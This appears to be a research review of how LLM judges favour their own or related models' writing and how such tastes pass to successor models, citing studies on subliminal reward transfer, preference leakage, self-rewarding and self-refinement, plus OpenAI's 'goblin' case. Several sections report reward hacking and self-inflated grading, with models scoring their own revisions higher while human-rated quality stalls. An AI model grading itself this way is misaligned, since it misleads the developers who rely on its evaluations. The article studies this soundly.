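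The two results may not conflict, because 450 transcripts are too few to detect a small bias. If they came evenly from the 24 models tested, about 56 were from Claude models. Given how closely the judges' scores agreed, the margin of error would be roughly 0.25 points either way. A bias of 2.6 per cent would be about 0.1 points on this scale, well within that margin, but one as large as the weakest vision-language model's would be about 0.5 points and should have been detectable. Petrova and Burden also report this residual only for Claude, and for the whole Claude family rather than for the judge's own answers.

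### Why a judge might prefer its own writing

Judges usually don't know who wrote an answer, so any self-preference has to come from something in the text. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) propose that judges prefer text they find predictable. They measured predictability by perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the words in a text, as it usually does for its own writing.

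Wataoka and colleagues had eight models judge pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5 per cent of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5 per cent of the time when they preferred its rival's. The researchers could not obtain GPT-4's perplexities, which measure how predictable a text is to a model. Four of the six open models favoured predictable text more strongly than people did. Most favoured it about equally whether or not one of the answers was their own.

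If this account is right, self-preference is a special case of a preference for familiar text, and a judge would also favour a successor trained on its answers. Later measurements support the account only in part. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which compared answers in different languages, found that a judge's preferences correlated only weakly (about −0.3 to −0.4) with perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to the judge. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) looked at the quarter of answers that each judge found most predictable, where self-preference should disappear if predictability explains it. The self-preference ratio there, where 1 means none, was 1.03 on health questions but 1.48 on programming tasks.

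#### Recognition

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models better at recognising their own text also preferred it more strongly. The rubric study found a similar pattern, with a ratio of 1.88 on programming tasks for answers the judge identified as its own. But this correlation does not show that recognition causes the preference, since the same familiar features could produce both.

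Other evidence counts against this explanation. Żatuchin cites two studies that found that models could not consistently recognise their own text. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the 2024 experiment on news summaries with their control, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less often than other models' inferior summaries. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, telling judges who had written each answer slightly reduced self-preference, when recognition should have increased it. However, according to Żatuchin's summary, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labelling an answer as the judge's own changed the answer's score, even though ordinary self-preference mostly vanished after controls.

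#### Shared training data

Models that learn from the same data may write alike and judge alike. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that training two different models on the same data reduced self-preference in both. *Who Judges Matters* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports that judges gave models from their own family an extra 3.4 to 8.4 points, even though no judge scored its own answers. This is the closest match to grading between generations, where a judge grades a related model rather than itself. The effect did not appear in every case, as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not especially favour each other's text in Żatuchin's analysis.

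The shared-data and predictability explanations are compatible, because training on similar text makes that text more predictable. Together they currently have better support than the recognition explanation, although neither fully explains the bias. Style also appears to contribute. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite both sets of answers in a single style, the bias score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. However, rewriting may also have narrowed the quality gap between the answers, which would lower the score of any judge that chose partly at random.

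### Length and layout

Preferences for form are easier to measure, because researchers can change the form of an answer and keep its content. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one with headings, lists and other formatting and the other in plain prose. Other pairs compared an answer with a version nearly three times as long that added no facts. The scores below are the share of pairs in which the judge chose the formatted or longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the other, so zero means no preference.

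| Judge | Formatted over plain | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

In a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted answer 57 per cent of the time, equivalent to about +0.14 if neither called a tie. Formatting may therefore help readers a little, but four of the five judges rewarded it far more than the annotators did. On the same scale, the extra preference for a model's own text in Żatuchin's analysis would be about +0.04. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the importance of layout, because Soumik's pairs compared fully formatted answers with unformatted ones, and competing answers in training usually differ less.

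Judges from three companies strongly preferred formatting, so switching between them would probably not stop models from learning to use it. Preferences about length vary more between judges. Claude Sonnet 4 mildly preferred the shorter answers, while *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three of its four judges. Successive models could therefore become wordier under one judge and more concise under the next.

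Asking judges to penalise wordiness may not work as intended either. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges' verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with answer length, compared with 0.44 for human raters. A judge that treats length as verbosity would penalise a long answer even if the question needed one.

In Ferbach and colleagues' selection model, with very many candidates per prompt and no ties, a judge with Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for formatting would raise the share of formatted answers from 50 to 88 per cent in one round. If the 1.9-point preference for a model's own text were entirely a preference for one feature of style, the share of answers with that feature would rise from 50 to about 68 per cent over ten rounds in the same model.

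## How a judge's taste reaches the next model

A judge's bias affects later generations only if the model it helps train picks up some of that bias. Commercial training usually combines scores with reused text, so it is hard to tell how much bias each passes on. A recent experiment isolates the effect of scores, while OpenAI's goblins show what can happen when rewarded text goes back into the training data.

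### Scores alone

A model fine-tuned on another model's number sequences or code can pick up that model's traits even when nothing in the data reveals them. Researchers call this subliminal learning. In the original experiments, the new model copied text that the older one had written. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether a trait can also pass when the older model only gives scores.

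The students were two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. They wrote lists of invented words in some runs and lists of numbers such as 4.27 in others. The researchers made each judge by giving a copy of the student's own starting model a liking for one animal, either with a system prompt (an instruction the model reads before anything else) or by fine-tuning. The judge scored each list by the logarithm of the probability it gave to that list, without writing a verdict. Lists containing the animals' names got the lowest score in their group, and the number lists could contain no letters. Training lasted 80 steps and used GRPO, with eight lists per prompt.

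Students change during training for many reasons, such as learning the required format. To isolate the effect of the animal, Kim and Choi trained the students in pairs that shared the same starting weights and prompts. One student's judge liked sloths, for example, and the other's liked lemurs. Before and after training, the researchers measured the log of the ratio between the probabilities of "sloth" and "lemur" on 40 questions about preferences. Transfer is then

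S = ½ × (change under the sloth judge − change under the lemur judge).

If the log ratio rose by 0.30 under the sloth judge and by 0.20 under the lemur judge, then both students moved towards sloths by 0.25 for reasons unrelated to the judge's animal, and S is 0.05. Under the simple model of restart and carry-over, the right test is to have two judges that differ in one taste each train a copy of the same model. This experiment is close to that test.

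Two students, two ways of creating the judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals gave 48 combinations, or cells. The researchers excluded two cells because too few of the student's lists followed the rules, and ran between 8 and 28 pairs of students in each of the others. Transfer was statistically significant in 17 cells at a false-discovery rate of 5 per cent, so about one of the 17 is likely to be a false alarm. All 17 effects were in the direction of the judge's animal, and six occurred with lists of numbers. The test may have missed transfer in the other 29 cells, because the effect was small compared with the variation between runs.

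#### Four stages

Kim and Choi explain the mixed results with a chain of four stages, which they call emission, absorption, transfer and behaviour. The trait can be lost at any of them. The first two come from an approximation for a single training step:

change in S ≈ learning rate × Σ d(c) × m(c).

The sum runs over the lists *c* that the student writes. The difference d(c) is half the gap between the two judges' scores for list *c*, after GRPO standardises them. The term m(c) measures how far the student's preference moves towards the first animal when training makes that list more likely.

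Emission requires the judge's animal to affect its scores, so that d(c) varies by more than chance. This happened in 45 of the 46 cells. Judges of invented words favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name. Judges of numbers favoured larger or smaller ones depending on the animal, though not according to its real size. This preference mostly remained when the prompt told the judge that it hated the animal, so the number scores largely reflected the animal's name being in the prompt rather than a liking for the animal. In a comparison of six cells, the prompt expressing love produced transfer in five, the one expressing hate in three, and a neutral mention in two.

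Absorption requires that the lists the judge favours move the student towards the judge's animal. In the formula, d(c) and m(c) must tend to be positive together. If they tend to have opposite signs, the first push moves the student away from the judge's animal. In one cell with elephants and tigers, the correlation between them was −0.42 and the student moved away from the judge's animal, although not reliably. Across 35 cells, the correlation averaged over several versions of each judge predicted the amount of transfer moderately well (r = 0.49).

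In the third stage, small pushes must add up while the student keeps changing, which also changes the lists it writes. The correlation sometimes appeared or reversed during training, so measurements at the start could not predict the outcome of an individual run.

The last stage is the student's behaviour. A student that assigns "sloth" a higher probability within a fixed sentence may not say "sloth" when it answers freely. The researchers found shifts in freely written answers in only two of the twelve cells they tested, both under one percentage point in each direction. Neither shift remains significant after correcting for the number of cells.

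#### Removing the trait from the scores

To confirm that the scores carried the trait, Kim and Choi had both judges score every list. They split each score into the part that the two judges shared and the part on which they differed, and then trained on

reward = shared part + α × difference.

An α of 1 gives the ordinary reward. Setting α to 0 lowered S by 0.107 in one cell and 0.084 in another, which removed the transfer, though the students still changed as much overall. The design almost guarantees this result, because with α at 0 both students in a pair receive the same score for the same list. It is still a useful check that the paired runs did not differ for some other reason. It also shows that the transfer came from the part of the score on which the judges differed, which made up only a few per cent of the score's variation.

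Another test replaced the eight scores in each group with fixed values that kept the same ranking. This did not detectably change the transfer. A judge's taste can therefore pass to a student even if it barely changes the scores, as long as it changes which answers rank higher. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation might not be enough to prevent this.

#### How small the effects are

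In the 17 cells, S ranged from about 0.01 to 0.08. At S = 0.035, the ratio between the two animals' probabilities differs by about 7 per cent between the paired students. If both students had started with equal probabilities for the two animals and changed only because of the judge's animal, one would prefer sloths 50.9 per cent of the time and the other 49.1 per cent.

The simple model roughly shows what this would mean over generations. Suppose one judge names sloths 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, a gap of about 4.4 in log-odds. An S of 0.035 puts the students 0.07 apart, so *k*, the strength of self-preference in that model, would be about 0.016. With carry-over and no shared taste (*a* = 0), the log-odds of a style would take about 44 generations to double. The percentages are invented, but *k* would stay small for any judge with a strong liking.

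Ordinary training could pass on much more than this. The researchers deliberately had the student write only text in which the trait could not appear, whereas a judge that favors bulleted lists can usually reward them directly in the answers it grades. Commercial training runs can also last far longer than 80 steps. On the other hand, the judge's score in this experiment was an exact probability. A judge that gives marks out of ten would give many similar answers the same mark, so rounding could erase the effect of a very slight taste.

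#### Judges from other models

When Kim and Choi used the other small model as the judge, none of the 46 cells met the test for transfer. They also tried two 8-billion-parameter judges, one from each model family, in eight cells where transfer had occurred, and again detected none. These judges still scored lists differently depending on their animal, but they favoured different lists than the student's own model did, and the correlation between the two sets of preferences was at most 0.12.

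This suggests that a taste with no visible trace passes mainly when the judge and the student start out as the same model. Self-rewarding methods meet this condition, as does training where the same weights write and grade. An older or larger related model may pass on much less in this way. Visible habits could still spread between families, because judges from different families can recognise and reward the same headings. Even with invented words, the two families shared one cue, the letters of the animals' names. For the Qwen student, how well a judge's scores aligned with the student at the start predicted the small differences in cross-family transfer (r = 0.84 over ten cells).

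#### Rude and harsh judges

Further runs replaced the animals with traits closer to style. One judge in each pair had a preference for being rude, harsh or persuasive, and the other for being polite, gentle or neutral. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers. There were twelve conditions, each with 40 pairs of runs, and transfer appeared at some point during training in seven of them. Six still showed it at the end, but in two of those six the student had moved away from the judge's preference.

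The strongest final effect came from a judge that favored harshness. The Qwen student trained under it described itself as harsher than its partner did, and the difference was large compared with the variation between runs. The effects were still small in practice, shifting the choices implied by the students' probabilities by no more than about one percentage point. Self-descriptions are only indirect evidence of how harshly a model would write to a user.

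The experiment covers only one generation. The judges stayed fixed, and no student graded another model. The experiment shows that scores can carry a taste that is invisible in the answers, but it does not show that the taste would grow if the student became the next judge.

### The goblins return to the training data

OpenAI first noticed how often its models mentioned creatures in November 2025. Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher asked that a check of its verbal habits include "goblin" and "gremlin". Since the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent and of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI did not consider this alarming at the time.

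A larger increase with GPT-5.4 led to a second investigation. At the time, ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and the system prompt for one of them, "Nerdy", included an instruction to use playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions. Its responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other ChatGPT responses.

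OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward for sounding nerdy was higher for answers with "goblin" or "gremlin". If the words had no effect on the reward, the figure would have been around half. The percentage measures how consistently these answers scored higher across datasets, not how much higher they scored.

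The habit also spread beyond the personality that the reward was meant for. As training made goblins more common with the Nerdy prompt, they became more common without it by nearly the same proportion. Goblins were much rarer without the prompt to begin with, so the absolute increase there was much smaller. If they appeared in 78 of every 10,000 Nerdy answers and 1 of every 10,000 others, tripling both would give 234 and 3, and most users would hardly notice the second change.

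The habit could then pass to the next release if developers put the rewarded answers into its supervised fine-tuning data. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as part of the same habit, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

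#### What caused the growth

The case is good evidence that a rewarded verbal habit can pass from one release to another through reused data, but weaker evidence that the data caused the increase. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the source of the problem, so the faulty reward may also have affected GPT-5.5 directly. Separating the two effects would require training one version with the old data and a corrected reward, and another with filtered data and the old reward.

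The increase also does not show that the judge's taste became stronger. For that to happen, the reward would have to favour goblins more because the model behind it used them more. OpenAI does not say whether the reward changed between releases. A fixed reward could produce the same rise if each release started from a model or dataset that already contained more goblins. OpenAI could check this by having the reward from each release score the same answers with and without creature words. If the bonus for goblins stayed constant while their frequency rose, a change in the judge could not explain the rise.

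Reused text can make a bias grow without a judge. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on real data mixed with biased text the model had written. Gender and cultural bias grew over repeated rounds and eventually harmed the model's results for majority groups as well. However, the researchers had prompted the model to write biased text, which makes growth more likely than with its ordinary output. In the experiments of Roe and colleagues, copying usually left a planted trait at the same strength or weaker, so it would be somewhat surprising if copying alone had caused the goblins' rise.

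#### The fixes and the later models

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, after which goblin mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. The company also removed the reward that favoured creatures, and it filtered examples containing creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. When employees noticed goblins in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the company added an instruction to its prompt. According to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026), the instruction was never to mention goblins, pigeons or several other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Such an instruction hides the habit from users but leaves the model's weights unchanged. If developers collected answers without it, creature words could enter the next dataset.

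The goblins were hard to find outside the situations that encouraged them. *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, informally tested five models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, by asking them to name a creature beginning with G. With no system prompt, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 chose "giraffe" all ten times, and only GPT-5.2 chose "goblin". When asked a question about fantasy and adventure, the two oldest models each mentioned goblins in one of ten answers, and the others never did. The post took this as evidence against reward training as the cause. But a model that habitually uses goblins in metaphors need not choose one when asked to name a creature, so a few direct questions can miss a stylistic bias that is obvious in everyday use.

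Whether the habit survived in later models is less certain. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) dates the overuse of "goblins" to GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.5, which suggests it had ended by GPT-5.6. But this is a passing remark, not a measurement of later models, and it links to OpenAI's account, which appeared before GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had joked that GPT-6 would have "extra goblins".

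Druck provides evidence about stylistic habits in general. The study compared 10,000 human articles with 90,000 articles on the same topics by nine models, and looked for words and phrases that a model overused. GPT-6 Astra overused around 3,700, slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 45 per cent of the habits found in either model occurred in both. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. If every habit compounded from release to release, successive models should share more of them. Many habits evidently disappear between releases and new ones replace them, although the study cannot show how many of the old habits developers removed on purpose.

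### Judges and the students of their relatives

A style passed on through text can also affect later grading, because the judge may detect in a student's answers the features it favours in its own. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) give that name to the advantage a model gains when its judge is related to the model that wrote its training data.

In one experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and separate copies of a student model were fine-tuned on each set of answers. The students were versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B without previous instruction training, which might have introduced another model's style. The three original models then judged the students by comparing their answers to two standard sets of questions.

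For any two students, the leakage score compares each student's win rate under its own teacher with its average win rate under both teachers:

leakage = average over both students of (win rate under own teacher − average win rate) ÷ average win rate.

Suppose two students are equally good, and GPT-4o and Gemini each choose their own student in 60 per cent of comparisons. Each student then has an average win rate of 50 per cent, and the score is 20 per cent. If the two judges agree on every comparison, the score is zero. Both judges compare the same answers, so a difference in quality between the students does not by itself produce leakage.

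| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

If the students are equally good, a score of 23.6 per cent means that each judge chose its own student about 62 per cent of the time. The effect appears only in the pairs that include Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may have had similar enough preferences, or taught their students similar enough styles, that neither student gained an advantage. The score measures only how far the judges disagree, so it cannot show whether Gemini or the other two were biased.

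#### Distance from the judge

Li and colleagues also varied the relationship between the judge and the writer of the training data, using GPT-4o, Gemini and the Mistral students.

| Who wrote the student's training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| An earlier student of the judge, using the same prompts | 19.3% |
| An earlier student of the judge, using new prompts | 22.3% |
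| Another model from the judge's series | 8.9% |
| A model from a newer series in the judge's family | 2.8% |

The second and third rows cover two steps of inheritance. A first student learned from the judge's answers, then wrote the answers that a second student learned from. The judge's advantage for the second student was nearly as large as for the first, so the features the judge liked persisted with little loss but did not grow. This agrees with Roe and colleagues' results, though they planted their features and these were ones a real judge happened to like.

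The last row is the most relevant to an older release grading a newer one. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed little favouritism towards students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. This could be because style changed between releases or because the weaker judges chose more at random.

#### Text compared with choices

The same study offers a rough comparison of the two routes. In one version, students first learned from human-written answers. Each teacher then only chose between two answers to a prompt, and the students trained on those choices with DPO. The leakage score was 5.2 per cent, about a fifth of the 23.6 per cent from training on the teachers' own text. Placing four of a teacher's answers in the student's prompt, with no training, produced no leakage (−2.7 per cent).

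A single set of a judge's choices therefore passed on much less of its taste than its text did, though repeated selection might narrow the gap. For text, Li and colleagues found that leakage rose with the teacher's share of the training data, with no threshold below which it disappeared. Mixing in human answers should thus reduce this leakage but not eliminate it.

#### The part that style plays

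The judges could not reliably identify their own students' answers, with accuracy between 30 and 53 per cent on tests where guessing would give 50. A small classifier trained to identify which of three students had written an answer was right 82 per cent of the time, so the teachers had consistent effects on the students' writing.

To find out which features mattered, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers while keeping their meaning. In the comparison between the GPT and Gemini students, removing distinctive style reduced leakage from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent, removing formatting reduced it to 9.8, and changing the wording reduced it to 11.2. Leakage fell less for Llama and Gemini, from 18.8 per cent to about 14.5 without distinctive style or formatting. Form evidently accounts for part of the effect, but the exact shares are less certain because every rewrite also added some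 of the rewriting model's habits to both students' answers, which would make them more alike.

Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and higher on writing and programming. The smallest students showed the most leakage. The researchers suggest that small models mainly learn the features that recur most often in their training data, such as format. If so, a small student might learn more of its teacher's style than of its teacher's ability.

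Judges do not always measurably favour models trained on their own family's output. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to coach dental hygiene students, using examples written by Claude Sonnet 5. Five judges scored the results, and none met the study's criterion for favouring its own family or the source of the training data. The judges marked each answer separately on seven measures, each with only a few possible scores, which left less room for a judge's stylistic preferences to affect the result than a choice between two answers would. The criterion was also strict, because a preference for the data's source had to appear in the scores for both trained models. A modest preference could therefore have gone undetected. No dental expert had graded the answers, so the study could not show which scores were right.

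## What happens when a model grades itself for several rounds

In Kim and Choi's experiment with animals, the judges stayed fixed and no student went on to grade another model. In self-rewarding training, by contrast, a model writes several answers to each prompt, scores them itself, and trains on the scores to produce a successor, which then does the same. If a judge's stylistic preferences grow stronger as its own writing changes, self-rewarding training is the most direct place to look for the effect.

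### Three models in 2024

Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading to make M1. M1 scored its own answers, and they used DPO on 3,964 pairs of those answers to make M2. They then repeated the process with 6,942 pairs of answers that M2 had written and scored, which produced M3. Each model started from its predecessor's weights (carry-over).

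| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Answer pairs ranked as people ranked them | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |

Over two rounds, answers more than doubled in length, even though the grading instructions reserved full marks for answers with nothing extraneous. The models also became better judges, as measured against human judgements. Human evaluators preferred the later models to a baseline by wider margins, but these evaluators were the researchers themselves, and they compared answers to only 50 prompts. The experiment can therefore be cited both by people who expect style to drift and by people who expect self-grading to improve a model's judgement.

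The two findings are compatible, because a judge's agreement with people reveals little about how strongly it favors longer answers. If the human annotators tended to rank fuller answers higher, a judge could agree with them more often just by favoring length more. The gains are also small. With 541 evaluation examples, a difference of one or two points between successive models could easily be chance. A direct test would have all three models judge the same pairs of answers, with equal content but different lengths, and check whether the preference for the longer one grew.

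Answers grew by 460 characters (42 per cent) in the first self-graded round and by 1,000 (64 per cent) in the second. The larger increase may only reflect more training, because the second round had 75 per cent more training pairs. Per 1,000 pairs, length grew by about 9 per cent in the first round and 7 per cent in the second. This comparison is rough because the researchers chose when to stop each run by checking the quality of its answers.

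Three models give only two growth rates, which many different curves would fit. If answers had kept growing by 64 per cent a round, M4 would have averaged about 4,200 characters and M5 about 6,900. On an S-shaped curve, which also accelerates at first, the averages might have been 3,200 and 3,400. Yuan and colleagues call their results preliminary and list both the number of rounds and the increase in length as questions for further work.

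### Four rounds with a newer model

Meta-Rewarding, a later variant, deliberately controlled length, so it cannot show how far length would grow by itself. The closest replication without such a control is in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which ran ordinary self-rewarding for four rounds as a baseline for its own method, using Llama 3.1 8B and the same five-point grading scale. The models were tested on AlpacaEval, which Yuan and colleagues also used, and on Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts. AlpacaEval measures length in characters and Arena-Hard measures it in tokens.

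| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length on AlpacaEval | 1,324 | 1,567 | 1,789 | 1,865 | 1,882 |
| Length on Arena-Hard | 652 | 578 | 592 | 592 | 613 |
| Win rate on AlpacaEval | 6.0% | 11.0% | 15.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% |

On AlpacaEval, answers grew longer by 18, 14, 4 and 1 per cent in successive rounds. An experiment that stopped after two rounds, as the 2024 experiment did, would have shown increases of 243 and 222 characters and no clear sign of a limit. On Arena-Hard, answers became shorter in the first round and stayed shorter than they had been originally, so the judge evidently did not reward length on every kind of prompt.

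Answer length may have levelled off at about 1,900 characters because the answers in each DPO pair became too similar, rather than because the judge favoured that length. In this loop, the current model writes both the preferred and the rejected answer. As the model improved, its best and worst answers became more alike. The gap between their GPT-4o-mini scores shrank ninefold over the rounds, which left DPO with little to learn from. In Ferbach and colleagues' theory, gains also shrink as scores become less varied.

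The researchers' own method restores the contrast between preferred and rejected answers. It takes the rejected answer from the original model whenever that model's worst answer scores lower, and it can take the preferred answer from a temporary model one training step ahead. With this method, answers on AlpacaEval reached 1,820 characters after one round and 2,063 after two, although each round involved two stages of DPO. The model could therefore still move towards longer answers when the two answers in each pair differed enough to learn from. In Roe and colleagues' experiments, training on pairs with a rejected answer from the original model also made planted traits grow.

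Answer length may not have leveled off in every model. AlpacaEval reports an ordinary win rate and one that corrects for length, and the ordinary rate rises relative to the corrected one as answers get longer. Mistral 7B's ordinary rate was 2.1 points below its corrected rate after the third round and 2.1 points above it after the fourth. Its answers were probably still getting longer, but this evidence is indirect and comes from one run.

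The researchers also repeated the four rounds with AutoJ-13B, an outside judge that never changed. The final model's ordinary win rate was 28.9 per cent, but its corrected rate was only 19.6 per cent. When Llama graded itself, the two rates were almost equal. Training with the fixed judge therefore probably led to longer answers than self-grading did. If so, the growth in length did not depend on each model inheriting and strengthening its predecessor's bias toward long answers.

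### When the model's own probabilities are the reward

A model can also grade itself without writing a verdict. In the loop that *Why Self-Rewarding Works* analyses, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it, and a penalty of strength β keeps the next model close to the current one. If training finds the best possible model under this objective, each answer's new probability is proportional to

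(old probability)^(1 + 1/β).

Suppose a model can answer only with a list or a paragraph, and β is 2. Each round then multiplies the log-odds of a list by 1.5. If lists start at 60 per cent, they rise to 65, 71 and 80 per cent over three rounds. If they start at 40 per cent, they fall to 35, 29 and 20 per cent. This is the carry-over case of the earlier model of restart and carry-over, with no shared taste (*a* = 0) and a self-preference *k* of 1/β. In theory, then, this kind of self-grading increases the share of whichever style is already more common in every round, and that share approaches 100 per cent.

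*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) ran self-rewarding on a small Llama 3 model for five rounds, from M2 to M6. The judge scored an answer by how much more probable it had become since the start of training. Average accuracy on five tests of science, common sense and mathematics fell from 81.0 per cent for M2 to 80.7, 79.3, 75.6 and finally 68.6 per cent for M6. Each drop was larger than the last, so errors of some kind were compounding.

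A steady stylistic bias is less likely to have compounded, because that would require most of the judges to favour the same style, and successive judges hardly agreed. When M2 and M3 ranked the same five answers, their rankings had an average correlation of −0.08, where 1 means identical order and −1 means reversed order. They picked the same best and worst answers 12 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for random rankings.

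The paper's method, CREAM, trains less confidently when the current judge disagrees with the previous one. With it, accuracy peaked at 83.7 per cent for M4 and was still 82.7 per cent for M6, and the correlation between M2's and M3's rankings rose to 0.84. CREAM protected the models' abilities, but it may also make stylistic drift more likely, since judges that agree on everything else may also agree on a style. The published tests measured accuracy and overall preference, which would not reveal such drift.

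### Refining an answer within one conversation

Other experiments involve no training. In self-refinement, a model writes an answer, criticises it, and rewrites it in response. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested six models over up to ten rounds of this process on translation, mathematics and writing sentences that included given words. For translation, they used 100 examples from each of four languages, including Yoruba and Igbo. The model scored each translation from −25 to 0, where 0 meant no errors. Self-bias was its score minus an independent score, usually from an automatic measure that compared the translation with a human one.

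As a check, a graduate student graded 50 of the Yoruba translations from each of three models before refinement and after ten rounds. The table gives the self-bias measured against those grades.

| Model | Before refinement | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The bias grew because the models gave their own work higher scores over the rounds, while human grades showed no measurable improvement in quality. In one example, GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence about four-month-old mice as being about four rats. Over two revisions it changed "he added" to "he clarified" and then "he elaborated", but did not correct the mistranslation. GPT-4's score for the translation rose from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score stayed at about −11. An automatic measure also found that fluency improved over the rounds, so self-refinement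 had improved the style without fixing the errors.

Part of this growth may come from the procedure rather than from the model becoming more biased toward its own writing. A revision replaced the previous version only if the model scored it higher, so the score could never fall. If eleven versions of a translation were equally good and the model's scores contained independent random errors with a standard deviation of 4 points, the highest score would overstate the quality by about 6.3 points on average, close to GPT-4's increase of 6.5.

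A second test fits this explanation. The researchers had three open models write several translations and pick the best by their own scores, as in a single round of self-rewarding. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, self-bias was 8.8 points with one translation, 14.1 with four and 20.9 with 32. The judge was the same each time, and only the number of translations it could choose from changed. So a developer who samples more answers per prompt could increase the effect of an existing bias, even if the bias isn't passed from one model to the next.

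There is also some evidence that models favor their own style. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrase translations by a separate system. GPT-4 and Gemini underrated the original translations, but all three models' bias moved upwards after paraphrasing, mainly because the paraphrases were worse and the models rated them as better.

Self-bias levelled off after the fifth round in Llama 2 70B but kept increasing in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. The type of task matters too. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether four models resisted program-verified corrections to their own drafts, and found little or no resistance. The results for translation may therefore not extend to tasks with checkable requirements.

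#### Essays and a fresh judge

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, chose a task where style matters more. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 revised 23 college application essays over five rounds and also graded them, giving each essay an overall score from 1 to 10 and separate scores for grammar, depth, detail and style. Twenty-three human annotators used the same criteria. Three of them graded each essay, and none saw two versions of the same one.

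With GPT-3.5, the judge's ratings climbed and stayed high, while the human ratings fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation were the only criteria on which both people and the judge saw continued improvement. On the other criteria, including style, human ratings stopped rising after one revision or eventually fell. With GPT-4, the gap between the judge's ratings and the human ratings was smaller, and human ratings were still rising in the later rounds.

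In the most informative comparison, a second copy of GPT-3.5 scored each essay without seeing the earlier conversation, and its ratings stayed close to the human ones. The judge in the conversation had the same weights, so its inflated scores came from the conversation history rather than a fixed bias toward its own prose. The inflation also depended on the author and judge seeing the same history. When one saw a single previous round and the other saw three, the gap between the judge's scores and human scores was no longer statistically significant.

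#### What refinement leaves behind

Self-refinement doesn't change a model's weights, so each new conversation starts with the same writer and the same judge, and neither experiment can show a trait passing from one generation to another. The experiments show how far a model's own grading can mislead it, and which features it improves in the meantime. Those features would reach a later model only if developers trained it on the refined text.

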